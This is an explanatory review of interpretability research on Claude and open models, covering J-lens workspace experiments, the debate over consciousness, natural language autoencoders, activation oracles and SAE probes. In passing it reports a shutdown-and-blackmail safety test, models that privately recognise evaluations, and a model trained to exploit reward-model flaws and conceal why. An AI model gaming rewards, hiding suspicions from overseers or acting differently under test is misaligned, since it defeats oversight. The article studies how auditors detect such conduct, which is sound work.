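Injecting a direction may make a model more likely to mention the concept even without introspection, as it did with the Golden Gate Bridge. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) argues in passing, in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, that with proper controls, explanations that don't involve introspection fit the results better.

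A variant of the test in Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, shows that a model can name a "detected" thought when there was nothing to detect. The researchers wrote the start of Claude's answer, including a claim to have detected an injected thought. With nothing injected, Claude's most likely next word was "elephant". The word wasn't arbitrary, because the researchers could already read "elephant" from the activations while Claude was processing the question. When they injected "lightning" during the question, Claude named lightning at the same point in its answer and no earlier. Its report depended on an internal state, which is one part of Lindsey's definition, but it could do so without Claude having noticed anything unusual.

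In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic described internal representations of emotions such as desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, calling them "emotion concepts". Steering with these representations changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. The researchers called this pattern "functional emotions" and said it doesn't imply that the model feels anything. The main objection to the name is that a representation of an emotion isn't an emotion. A model needs some concept of desperation just to predict what a desperate character in a novel will say next.

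Writers who cite the April paper can also easily drop the word "concepts". In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) cite the paper and write that Claude exhibits continuous variations in "emotional intensity".

### The J-lens and the J-space

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory. It describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes conscious, in the sense that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processors. Philosophers call this availability "access consciousness" to distinguish it from subjective experience.

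People can usually put the contents of their workspace into words. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for directions that dispose a model to say particular words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is based on this average:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the second vector changes per small change in each number in the first. If increasing a number at layer ℓ by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer by 0.02 in one context and 0.04 in another, the ratios are 2 and 4, and the averaged table contains 3. The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts because they wanted to capture a general disposition to say a word, separate from the activation's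 effect in any one context.

To read an activation h, they compute

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) h))

J(ℓ) converts the activation into an estimate of its effect on the last layer, and "norm" rescales the result. W is the fixed matrix the model uses to score tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which give a ranked list of words. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and applies the remaining steps directly to h.

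The calculation also gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so these vectors may span all of it. The researchers therefore define the J-space as only those activations that can be built from a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, each with a positive strength. They call the exact limit somewhat arbitrary. When they set it to the number of vectors typically active, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, after they subtracted what the same number of random directions would explain.

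No neurons are reserved for the J-space, and its directions lie in the same residual stream as everything else. The words "space" and "workspace" wrongly suggest a separate compartment.

### Changing what Claude reports

In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens readout. When they swapped the J-lens vector for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude answered "Rugby".

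This is almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose these vectors for their effect on what the model says. It is less obvious whether other parts of the model's representation of rugby would work equally well. To find out, they took the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about rugby" and similar prompts, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each concept vector into the part that 16 J-lens vectors could reproduce and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

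| What the researchers swapped | Target word in Claude's top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% of trials |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

When they also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values throughout the model, the 5% fell to zero. So even the remainder's small effect seems to have reached the answer through the J-space.

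The experiment shows that the J-space direction is much more effective than the remainder at equal strength, but not that 6% of a representation normally produces nearly all of the effect. The researchers rescaled every change to the same size before comparing them. When the whole vector has a length of 1, a part with 6.5% of the variance has a length of √0.065, or about 0.25, and the remainder has a length of about 0.97. Equalising them makes the J-space part almost four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it is in the concept vector itself.

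### Changing an intermediate step

A direction that makes a model say "spider" may not be the one it uses to reason about spiders. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, Claude answered "6".

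They repeated this with 50 two-step questions and other randomly chosen swaps. The swap made the expected new answer Claude's top choice in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5. The vector for "ant" may already contain some of the vector for "6", in which case the model needn't have taken a second step. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer directly, which suggests the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

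The researchers also split the representation of the intermediate step, as they had done with the concept vectors. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part redirected the answer 61% of the time and swapping the remainder redirected it 28% of the time, a much smaller gap than 59% against 5%. When they held the J-lens coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time. But this also keeps the original concept in place, so the 6% mainly shows which signal has more effect on the answer when the two conflict.

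Global workspace theory also predicts that many processes can read the same information. Anthropic illustrated this in its July announcement by swapping "France" for "China" in four questions. Claude then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. The paper's full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, so the announcement's example is genuine but comes from the most favourable category.

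When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, suggests that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, and warns that it would be premature to call the second one "conscious".

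### Removing the J-space

If the J-space is needed for reasoning in general, removing it should damage some abilities much more than others. At each token, over a range of layers, the researchers removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to output, so that the removal wouldn't simply prevent it from giving its answer.

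With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, which fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results the model hasn't written down.

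In the announcement, Anthropic described this as deleting the J-space "entirely" and wrote that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Both phrases are too strong. About 25 vectors are typically active, so removing ten at a time leaves others in place. Claude's performance fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation and a trivia quiz, as well as on analogies, summaries and sonnets. Few people would call recalling trivia a higher-order function, and in the same announcement Anthropic lists "recalling simple facts" among the things Claude doesn't need the J-space for.

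The paper's way of sorting tasks doesn't settle this. The researchers predict that "automatic" tasks will survive without the J-space, but they also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as surviving without it. Under that definition, the prediction can't fail. They acknowledge that they can't yet tell in advance whether a new task will need the J-space. The ablation shows only that these ten-vector removals destroyed performance on two-step questions and spared several other abilities.

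### What the researchers disclaim

The workspace paper's disclaimer about the brain's architecture rests on two main differences. According to the theory, separate processors in the brain compete to put information into the workspace, which broadcasts it back to them through recurrent loops. The researchers found no clearly separated processors in Claude, and information moves through a transformer's layers in one direction, without loops, within a single pass.

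They also take no position on whether access consciousness brings subjective experience with it. One of their experiments could be misread as evidence that Claude has such experience. When they removed J-space content while Claude described its stream of consciousness, its language became flatter and more mechanical. But the same thing happened when Claude described the experience of a person opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The J-space seems to support writing about experience, whether that experience is attributed to Claude or to someone else.

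The researchers also qualify where the workspace begins and ends. They divide the model into "sensory" layers, covering roughly the first third, then "workspace" layers, and finally a few "motor" layers in which the readout mostly matches the next token. They admit that they drew the last boundary somewhat after the fact and have no principled definition that separates workspace from motor representations. They are also unsure about the first boundary, because the early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or may contain such content that the J-lens cannot read.

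The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates these concepts.

### Hoel's argument that the result is trivial

Hoel's objection to the workspace paper has five parts:

1. The J-lens measures how strongly an activation disposes the model to report a word, averaged over contexts.
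2. Workspace theories normally require separate modules and recurrent loops. Anthropic dropped these requirements and kept properties that naturally accompany reportability.
3. A theory of consciousness is testable only if its predictions can disagree with the evidence that a system is conscious, and that evidence usually consists of reports.
4. A workspace built out of reportability can't disagree with reports, so finding one is trivial.
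5. The division into three groups of layers is the main finding that the method didn't build in, and open models may not have it.

The first premise is correct, and the researchers themselves say that the J-lens should, by construction, relate to what the model reports. Hoel adds that even the logit lens, a more direct measure of what the model is about to say, captures much of the same structure.

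Reportability could quite easily fail to involve internal reasoning or generalisation, which is a problem for the second premise, where Hoel asks how it could. The "spider" vector might have controlled whether Claude said "spider" without affecting its answer about the number of legs. An intervention might also have affected every use of a concept equally, but the language swap changed Claude's answers about the passage and left its continuation in Spanish. Because the experiments could have come out differently, they are informative about how the model computes. The ablation is also informative, because the researchers deliberately spared the words the model was about to say.

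Hoel partly concedes this, describing the work as interesting research on reportability and its possible usefulness for multi-step reasoning. The argument is much stronger in the third and fourth premises, which target a claim about consciousness. Changing "8" to "6" can't show whether a system that reasons this way has experiences. The result is evidence of consciousness only to someone who already defines consciousness as availability for report and reasoning, and the experiment gives no reason to accept or reject that definition.

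The fifth premise depends on measuring how similarly the J-lens vectors are arranged in each pair of layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers formed three blocks. The researchers noted that the transitions were more gradual in some other models, and that sampling only some layers made the blocks look sharper. Hoel cites an outside analysis of open models in which no sharp three-part structure appeared. If those models hold similar conversations, Hoel argues, then either the workspace isn't needed for such behaviour or the reports aren't good evidence of it. Hoel also warns against relying on the analysis, which was someone else's and wasn't an exact replication.

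Better evidence comes from one open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic invited to review the paper, reports a partial replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). They found four or five bands of layers, less clean than Anthropic's three. *R-lens*, an Alignment Forum post that introduces a modified lens, reports only two or three bands in the same model. The number of bands evidently depends on the lens as well as the model, so it is weak evidence for or against a workspace.

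Nanda's replication of the functional results was mixed. Changing what the model reported had a weak but positive effect, and experiments on holding a concept in mind had moderate success. The poetry and arithmetic results didn't replicate, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. That leaves open the explanation that "France" overlaps with "Paris", which Anthropic's timing test was meant to exclude. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy.

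Nanda is nevertheless convinced by the overall evidence that Claude stores intermediate results in a kind of "working memory", but has no strong opinion on whether this resembles a global workspace. "Working memory" is also a term from psychology, but it implies less than "global workspace", and the swaps support it more directly.

### Dehaene and Naccache's commentary

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, and they call the discovery of the J-space "a landmark in consciousness research". They exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey in May and June 2026, while the work was in progress, and some of their questions led to new experiments.

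Under their theory, a conscious machine must make information globally available for flexible use and must monitor itself. They think the J-space clearly meets the first requirement, because the researchers searched only for words the model could report and found that the model also reasons with them. They see preliminary signs of the second. For example, when Claude is told to suppress a concept and fails, words such as "damn" appear in the J-lens readout.

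One of their main reservations was about ignition. In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends either to enter the workspace fully or to fade. Anthropic's researchers responded by blending the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about the layer where the workspace was supposed to begin, it switched sharply from one country to the other. The same pattern appeared in a measurement that didn't use the J-lens, so the lens alone can't account for it. Hoel replies that a model has to commit to one interpretation at some point. That is a fair reason not to treat the switch as a sign of consciousness, but it doesn't explain why the switch occurs near that layer.

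The workspace's capacity also seemed too large, at about 25 active vectors, since most estimates of human working memory allow three or four items. Further tests suggested that many of the 25 are aspects of one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present anywhere in the workspace layers at a given moment, and one or two in any single layer.

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed tests that researchers use on people, including one in which the participant has to avoid an obvious response. Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid France about five times as often. This result is useful evidence about the model whether or not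 one accepts the theory, because it distinguishes withholding a concept from saying it.

Other differences remained after these exchanges. Claude has no body, keeps no lasting memory of a conversation in its connections, and shows no activity of its own between inputs. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has any sense of a continuous self. They still conclude that, on a functional view of consciousness, many of Claude's features point to "some degree" of consciousness.

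That conclusion depends on their functional view of consciousness. They hold that being conscious is entering the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", and they expect subjective experience to stop seeming like a separate problem as scientists learn more. Hoel thinks that equating the two in this way makes a theory untestable. The two sides mostly agree about what the experiments found but disagree about what "conscious" means, a dispute that is older than language models.

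### Better lenses and content outside the J-space

A later method, the R-lens, detects some concepts in earlier layers than the J-lens does. It works like the J-lens but simplifies the backward calculation through the layers, treating some nonlinear steps as constants so that errors build up less. In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens detected "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens did not detect it until layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

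*R-lens* also reports a test on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens directions for the intermediate step reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens directions. The early layers of these open models therefore contain information that a lens can put into words and that the model uses. If the same is true of Claude, its workspace appears to start a third of the way through the model at least partly because of the J-lens's limits. The sharp switch between blended countries would still need an explanation, since it doesn't depend on the lens.

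Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced a further version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates* in October. It groups the activations at each layer, computes a separate average Jacobian for each group, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens calculation and filters out spurious words. They report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. The improvement is useful to anyone who wants to know what a model is computing, including auditors looking for signs of misbehaviour. However, because the method removes some poor readouts and spurious words, a tidy readout is now weaker evidence that the model's internal contents are tidy.

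Small models may contain little that these lenses can detect. *J-Lens*, a report of a failed replication on GPT-2, found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. The replication used 30 text sequences and then 150, compared with Anthropic's 1,000. Nanda notes that as few as ten prompts work almost as well in Anthropic's own comparisons, so the smaller samples probably don't explain the result. The R-lens also had no advantage over the J-lens in the smallest models.

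Most of a model's activity lies outside the J-space, and some of it can still carry recognisable concepts. Viswanath divided vectors for concepts such as "secrecy" and "elephant" into a J-space part and a remainder, and injected each into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model reported the J-space part but not the remainder, although a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into text, could detect the remainder. Viswanath also found that reportability rose smoothly as the J-space part was allowed to include more directions. In this model, at least, the boundary of the "workspace" therefore depends on how many directions the researcher chooses to include.

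## Explanations of activations written by language models

A lens gives only a ranked list of words, which the reader has to piece together. Newer methods train a language model to describe an activation in whole sentences. One safety test gave Claude Opus 4.6 the information that an engineer planned to shut it down, along with a secret it could have used for blackmail. The model did not attempt blackmail or mention that the situation might be a test. But when Anthropic ran a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on its activations, the output included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

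That sentence is hard to read as anything but a thought Claude kept to itself, and the title of Anthropic's May 2026 announcement, *Turning Claude's thoughts into text*, encourages this reading. The public demo that Anthropic released with the website Neuronpedia invites users to "analyze the model's thoughts" and warns them that the explanations can be incorrect.

### From activation to text and back

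An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation at the point in its prompt where the vector for a word would normally go, and writes a few short passages describing it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error

average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. An SAE has the same goal, but uses a dictionary of directions where an NLA uses English.

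The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer outputs separate words, and the error can't be traced back through them, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It tries out descriptions, and training makes those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

This objective doesn't require readable English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), the paper behind the announcement, reports that some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers now penalise the verbalizer for drifting from the writing style it learns in a warm-up phase. For that phase, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. So an NLA's output reads like a train of thought partly because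 the verbalizer learned to write from Claude's guesses.

The two models don't seem to have developed a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a question about an activation, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained one in *Activation Oracles* (2025) on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples asked about a chatbot's instructions, some were yes-or-no classifications, and some asked for the words just before or after the activation.

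Unlike an NLA, an oracle is rewarded in training for correct answers, but only on questions whose answers the researchers already know. Other researchers had trained models to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. On these models, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It often guessed wrong and had not been trained to express doubt.

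The wording of a question can suggest an answer. If an auditor asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can answer yes because that sounds plausible. An NLA gets no such cue, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to what it mentions unprompted. Oracles can also give vague answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an earlier test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes part of this vagueness to training questions whose answers are hard to retrieve from the activations.

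### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from text that identifies it, even if the text doesn't explain what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine an explanation in two parts. The first is that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. The second part, which is what an auditor wants to know, is rewarded only if its wording brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original, and a false account of the state's purpose would get the same reward if it brought the activation equally close.

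Training puts some pressure on NLAs to make true claims, but it seems weak. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, deleting true ones hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. However, deleting false claims related to the topic hurt more than deleting unrelated ones, and both trends were noisy. This would explain why NLAs make false claims that fit the topic. Given a text about the historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, for example, an NLA named a source that the text didn't mention. The researchers call the rate of false claims about the input "substantial", and it stayed roughly flat throughout training.

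*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. The paper used the reconstructor of one publicly released NLA to judge which explanation best matched an activation. The NLA's own explanation beat explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same explanation with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation, the original won only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is barely distinguishable from guessing. The result comes from one NLA and a small sample, but the test was easy, because the judge could compare each explanation with the real activation, which a human reader can't do, and the false claims were about the text rather than the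 model's reasoning.

An NLA's explanations can become less useful as its reconstructions improve. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested them throughout training. Every score rose in the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at naming plausible methods for maths problems and at conveying when a book was written. Details that helped the reconstructor more may have displaced this information.

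Bazzani and Mossing also found a partial remedy. They added a short final phase of training in which a language model judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made the explanations substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. The judge can only reward true claims that it can check, so claims about the reasoning of the model being explained get no direct benefit.

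### How well the NLAs scored

The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each read one layer. They explained 60% to 80% of the variance in that layer's activations, after the researchers rescaled all activations to the same length. The NLAs typically explained 30% to 40% after the warm-up, before the verbalizer and the reconstructor began training together.

The explanations also became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as traits of the user that the conversation implies. Scores rose on all five for all three models, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on the classification test. A language model that only read the input would probably do well on all five, as the researchers point out, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but can't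 show that NLAs are needed.

The auditing benchmark is harder. Researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes and concealed why. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting known flaws. According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data, and auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

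That is a real improvement, but the auditors with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time. They also had help that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack, because the researchers chose a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from an NLA trained at a later layer included some of the individual biases but not the reward-model terms that linked them. When auditors could search the documents used to teach the model about the flaws, with no other training data mixed in, they did well without an NLA, and having one did not improve their results.

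### Checking an explanation by other means

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the reply was in Russian, and the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The prompt contained the word "vodka", but the explanations started mentioning Russian before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations they looked at, each with a switch to a different language, the explanations kept referring to the language the model was about to use, and almost never to other foreign languages.

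This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply that someone had forgotten to translate, which would teach the model to look for signs of the user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Because the search didn't depend on the NLA being right, the find is good independent support for the general theme of the explanations, though not for each sentence in them. In the announcement, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the data "caused" the switching. That is likely, but the direct test would be to retrain the model without those examples.

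Researchers can also check an explanation by editing it. For the carrot couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the NLA's explanation, rebuilt both versions as activations, and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between them. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" in many samples, though the researchers describe the steering as successful only about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the edited one had no effect on Opus 4.6. As with other steering, this shows that the direction can affect the rhyme, but not that the model was thinking the sentence in the explanation.

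Claims that a model secretly knows it is being tested are much harder to check. Anthropic wrote that NLAs indicate Claude "is aware it is being evaluated" on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. To get such figures, the researchers explained 50 random tokens from each response and counted a response as aware if a grader flagged even one. One passage that counted was "Consistent with swebench task format". A model can recognise a benchmark's format without concluding that it is being tested, so "aware it is being evaluated" is too strong for this example.

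The researchers ran three checks. The measure was higher on most of the tests than in ordinary use, and it was under 1% for claude.ai conversations. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same. These results show that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would pass all three checks without being a belief about testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they can't observe the belief itself, and recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

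The absence of such a passage also doesn't show that a model has no suspicion. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure found less awareness than Claude had openly expressed, and even the explanations for tokens right next to where Claude stated its suspicion didn't mention it.

### Whether the text comes from the activation or the prompt

An activation contains a lot of information about the text the model has just read. A verbalizer could therefore roughly reconstruct that text and write a plausible explanation from it alone. Researchers call this text inversion. The explanation might be accurate, but an auditor could have got it by giving the prompt to any good model.

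Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods older than NLAs. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a verbalizer trained to answer questions about the activations of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%. The same model also averaged 64% when given only the text. They then taught invented facts about invented people to the target model, whose activations were being read, and the verbalizers got none of them right. When they taught the facts only to the verbalizer, it gave the invented answer to questions about favourite foods 45% of the time, although the target model had never learned those facts.

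Later tools do better on this kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues used their own set of fictional people, with facts that nobody could guess from the names, and gave the target model only a name. Their oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly on open models, compared with 5% without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. Most answers were still wrong, but the oracles couldn't have copied the correct ones from the text.

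There is similar evidence for verbalizers trained by reconstruction. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one such verbalizer to three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The explanations differed even though the text was identical for all three, which text inversion can't explain. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. The verbalizer may have made some of these inferences itself, but the result is hard to explain if it only repeats the prompt.

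But knowing what a model represents may not reveal why it acted as it did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with NLAs, activation oracles or SAEs than with the transcript alone.

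The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the behaviour and the factor that influenced it, but explicitly connected them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. This is evidence against reading an explanation as the reason for what a model did, but not against using NLAs to suggest experiments, because the agent in the study wasn't allowed to intervene on the model.

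### Wording that fits the evidence

When a researcher has a single uncorroborated explanation, it is accurate to write that "the NLA's explanation of this activation mentions that the user may be Russian", and to add that this suggests a hypothesis. If the same theme appears at many tokens, the researcher has better evidence and can write that "the explanations repeatedly mention Russian". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that repeated claims are more often true and that broad themes are more reliable than specific details, though they could check this only for claims about the text. Without corroboration, a researcher isn't justified in writing "Claude thought the user was Russian" or in putting the explanation in quotation marks as if Claude had said it.

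A corroborated explanation supports only the claims about the model that the check covers. In the language case, a researcher can write that the model represented the user's supposed language before it replied, and that it probably learned to do so from matching training data. In the blackmail case, a researcher can write that Claude's activations contain information that tends to distinguish tests from ordinary use. The sentence about a scenario "designed to manipulate me" should still be attributed to the verbalizer, not to Claude.

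## Tests against simpler methods

Checking explanations one at a time is slow, and it works only when a researcher can find the answer some other way. Researchers can also test a method by comparing it with simpler ones on a practical task. If SAEs reveal the concepts a model works with, they should help someone detect those concepts in new text, change how the model behaves, or find something unexpected in it. If a linear probe or a plain prompt does the task better, the claim that SAEs reveal those concepts looks weaker.

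### Usefulness as a test of understanding

Comparing SAEs with simpler methods on a task like spotting harmful requests doesn't depend on scores that interpretability researchers devised for their own tools, because the task has right answers whatever one thinks of SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda recalls that the Google DeepMind team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations and learned little from it, because it was unclear what a better score was worth.

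The test can mislead in both directions, because a method's usefulness doesn't show how well it explains the model. A correct and complete account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 would be of little use to anyone who just wants the sum. Asking a model to write about baseball reliably produces text about baseball, but it doesn't show the user how the model produces that text.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post behind the talk, recommends measuring progress mainly by such tasks. One reader commented that judging research by its expected payoff steers people away from basic science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen how their theories would be useful. That objection is fair when deciding which research to fund, but it matters less when judging a claim of understanding, because the task can simply be a prediction. For example, DeepMind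 suggests finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model acting deceptively. The team also warns that a task can be a poor stand-in for the real goal, as when a lie detector passes every test but might only catch models that write "I should lie now".

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test they had expected to favour SAEs. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including in kinds of prompt that the detector had not been trained on.

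An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They could still help by arranging the information better. A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it may rely on incidental patterns in the training data, such as punctuation. A probe that uses only a few SAE features would have fewer chances to do that if the features correspond to real concepts.

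The researchers trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some were harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, and some were harmless instructions about harmful-looking text, such as a request to count its words. They tested the probes on another 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions, such as listing synonyms. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

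The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind. But it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had expected SAEs to have the advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

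Part of the problem was reconstruction error. The SAE lost information that mattered mostly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations scored 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the failure:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would lose.
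- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or missed some of them.
- Accidental patterns may have features just as clean as the genuine ones, so using few features gives no protection.

They guess that both explanations are partly right. The first could be true even if every feature were accurate, while the second would mean the SAE is defective. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

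The team gave basic research on SAEs lower priority, citing this result and negative results from other groups. They still expected to use SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour.

### A hundred and thirteen datasets

A result on one task could come from an unlucky choice of task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 tasks, each a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The study isn't fully independent of DeepMind's, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

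The study simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and then uses it on new data. It tested whether adding SAE probes to the practitioner's five ordinary methods improved the final result. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training examples or when the classes were very unequal in size. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did not help when up to half the training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

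One feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUC was only 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

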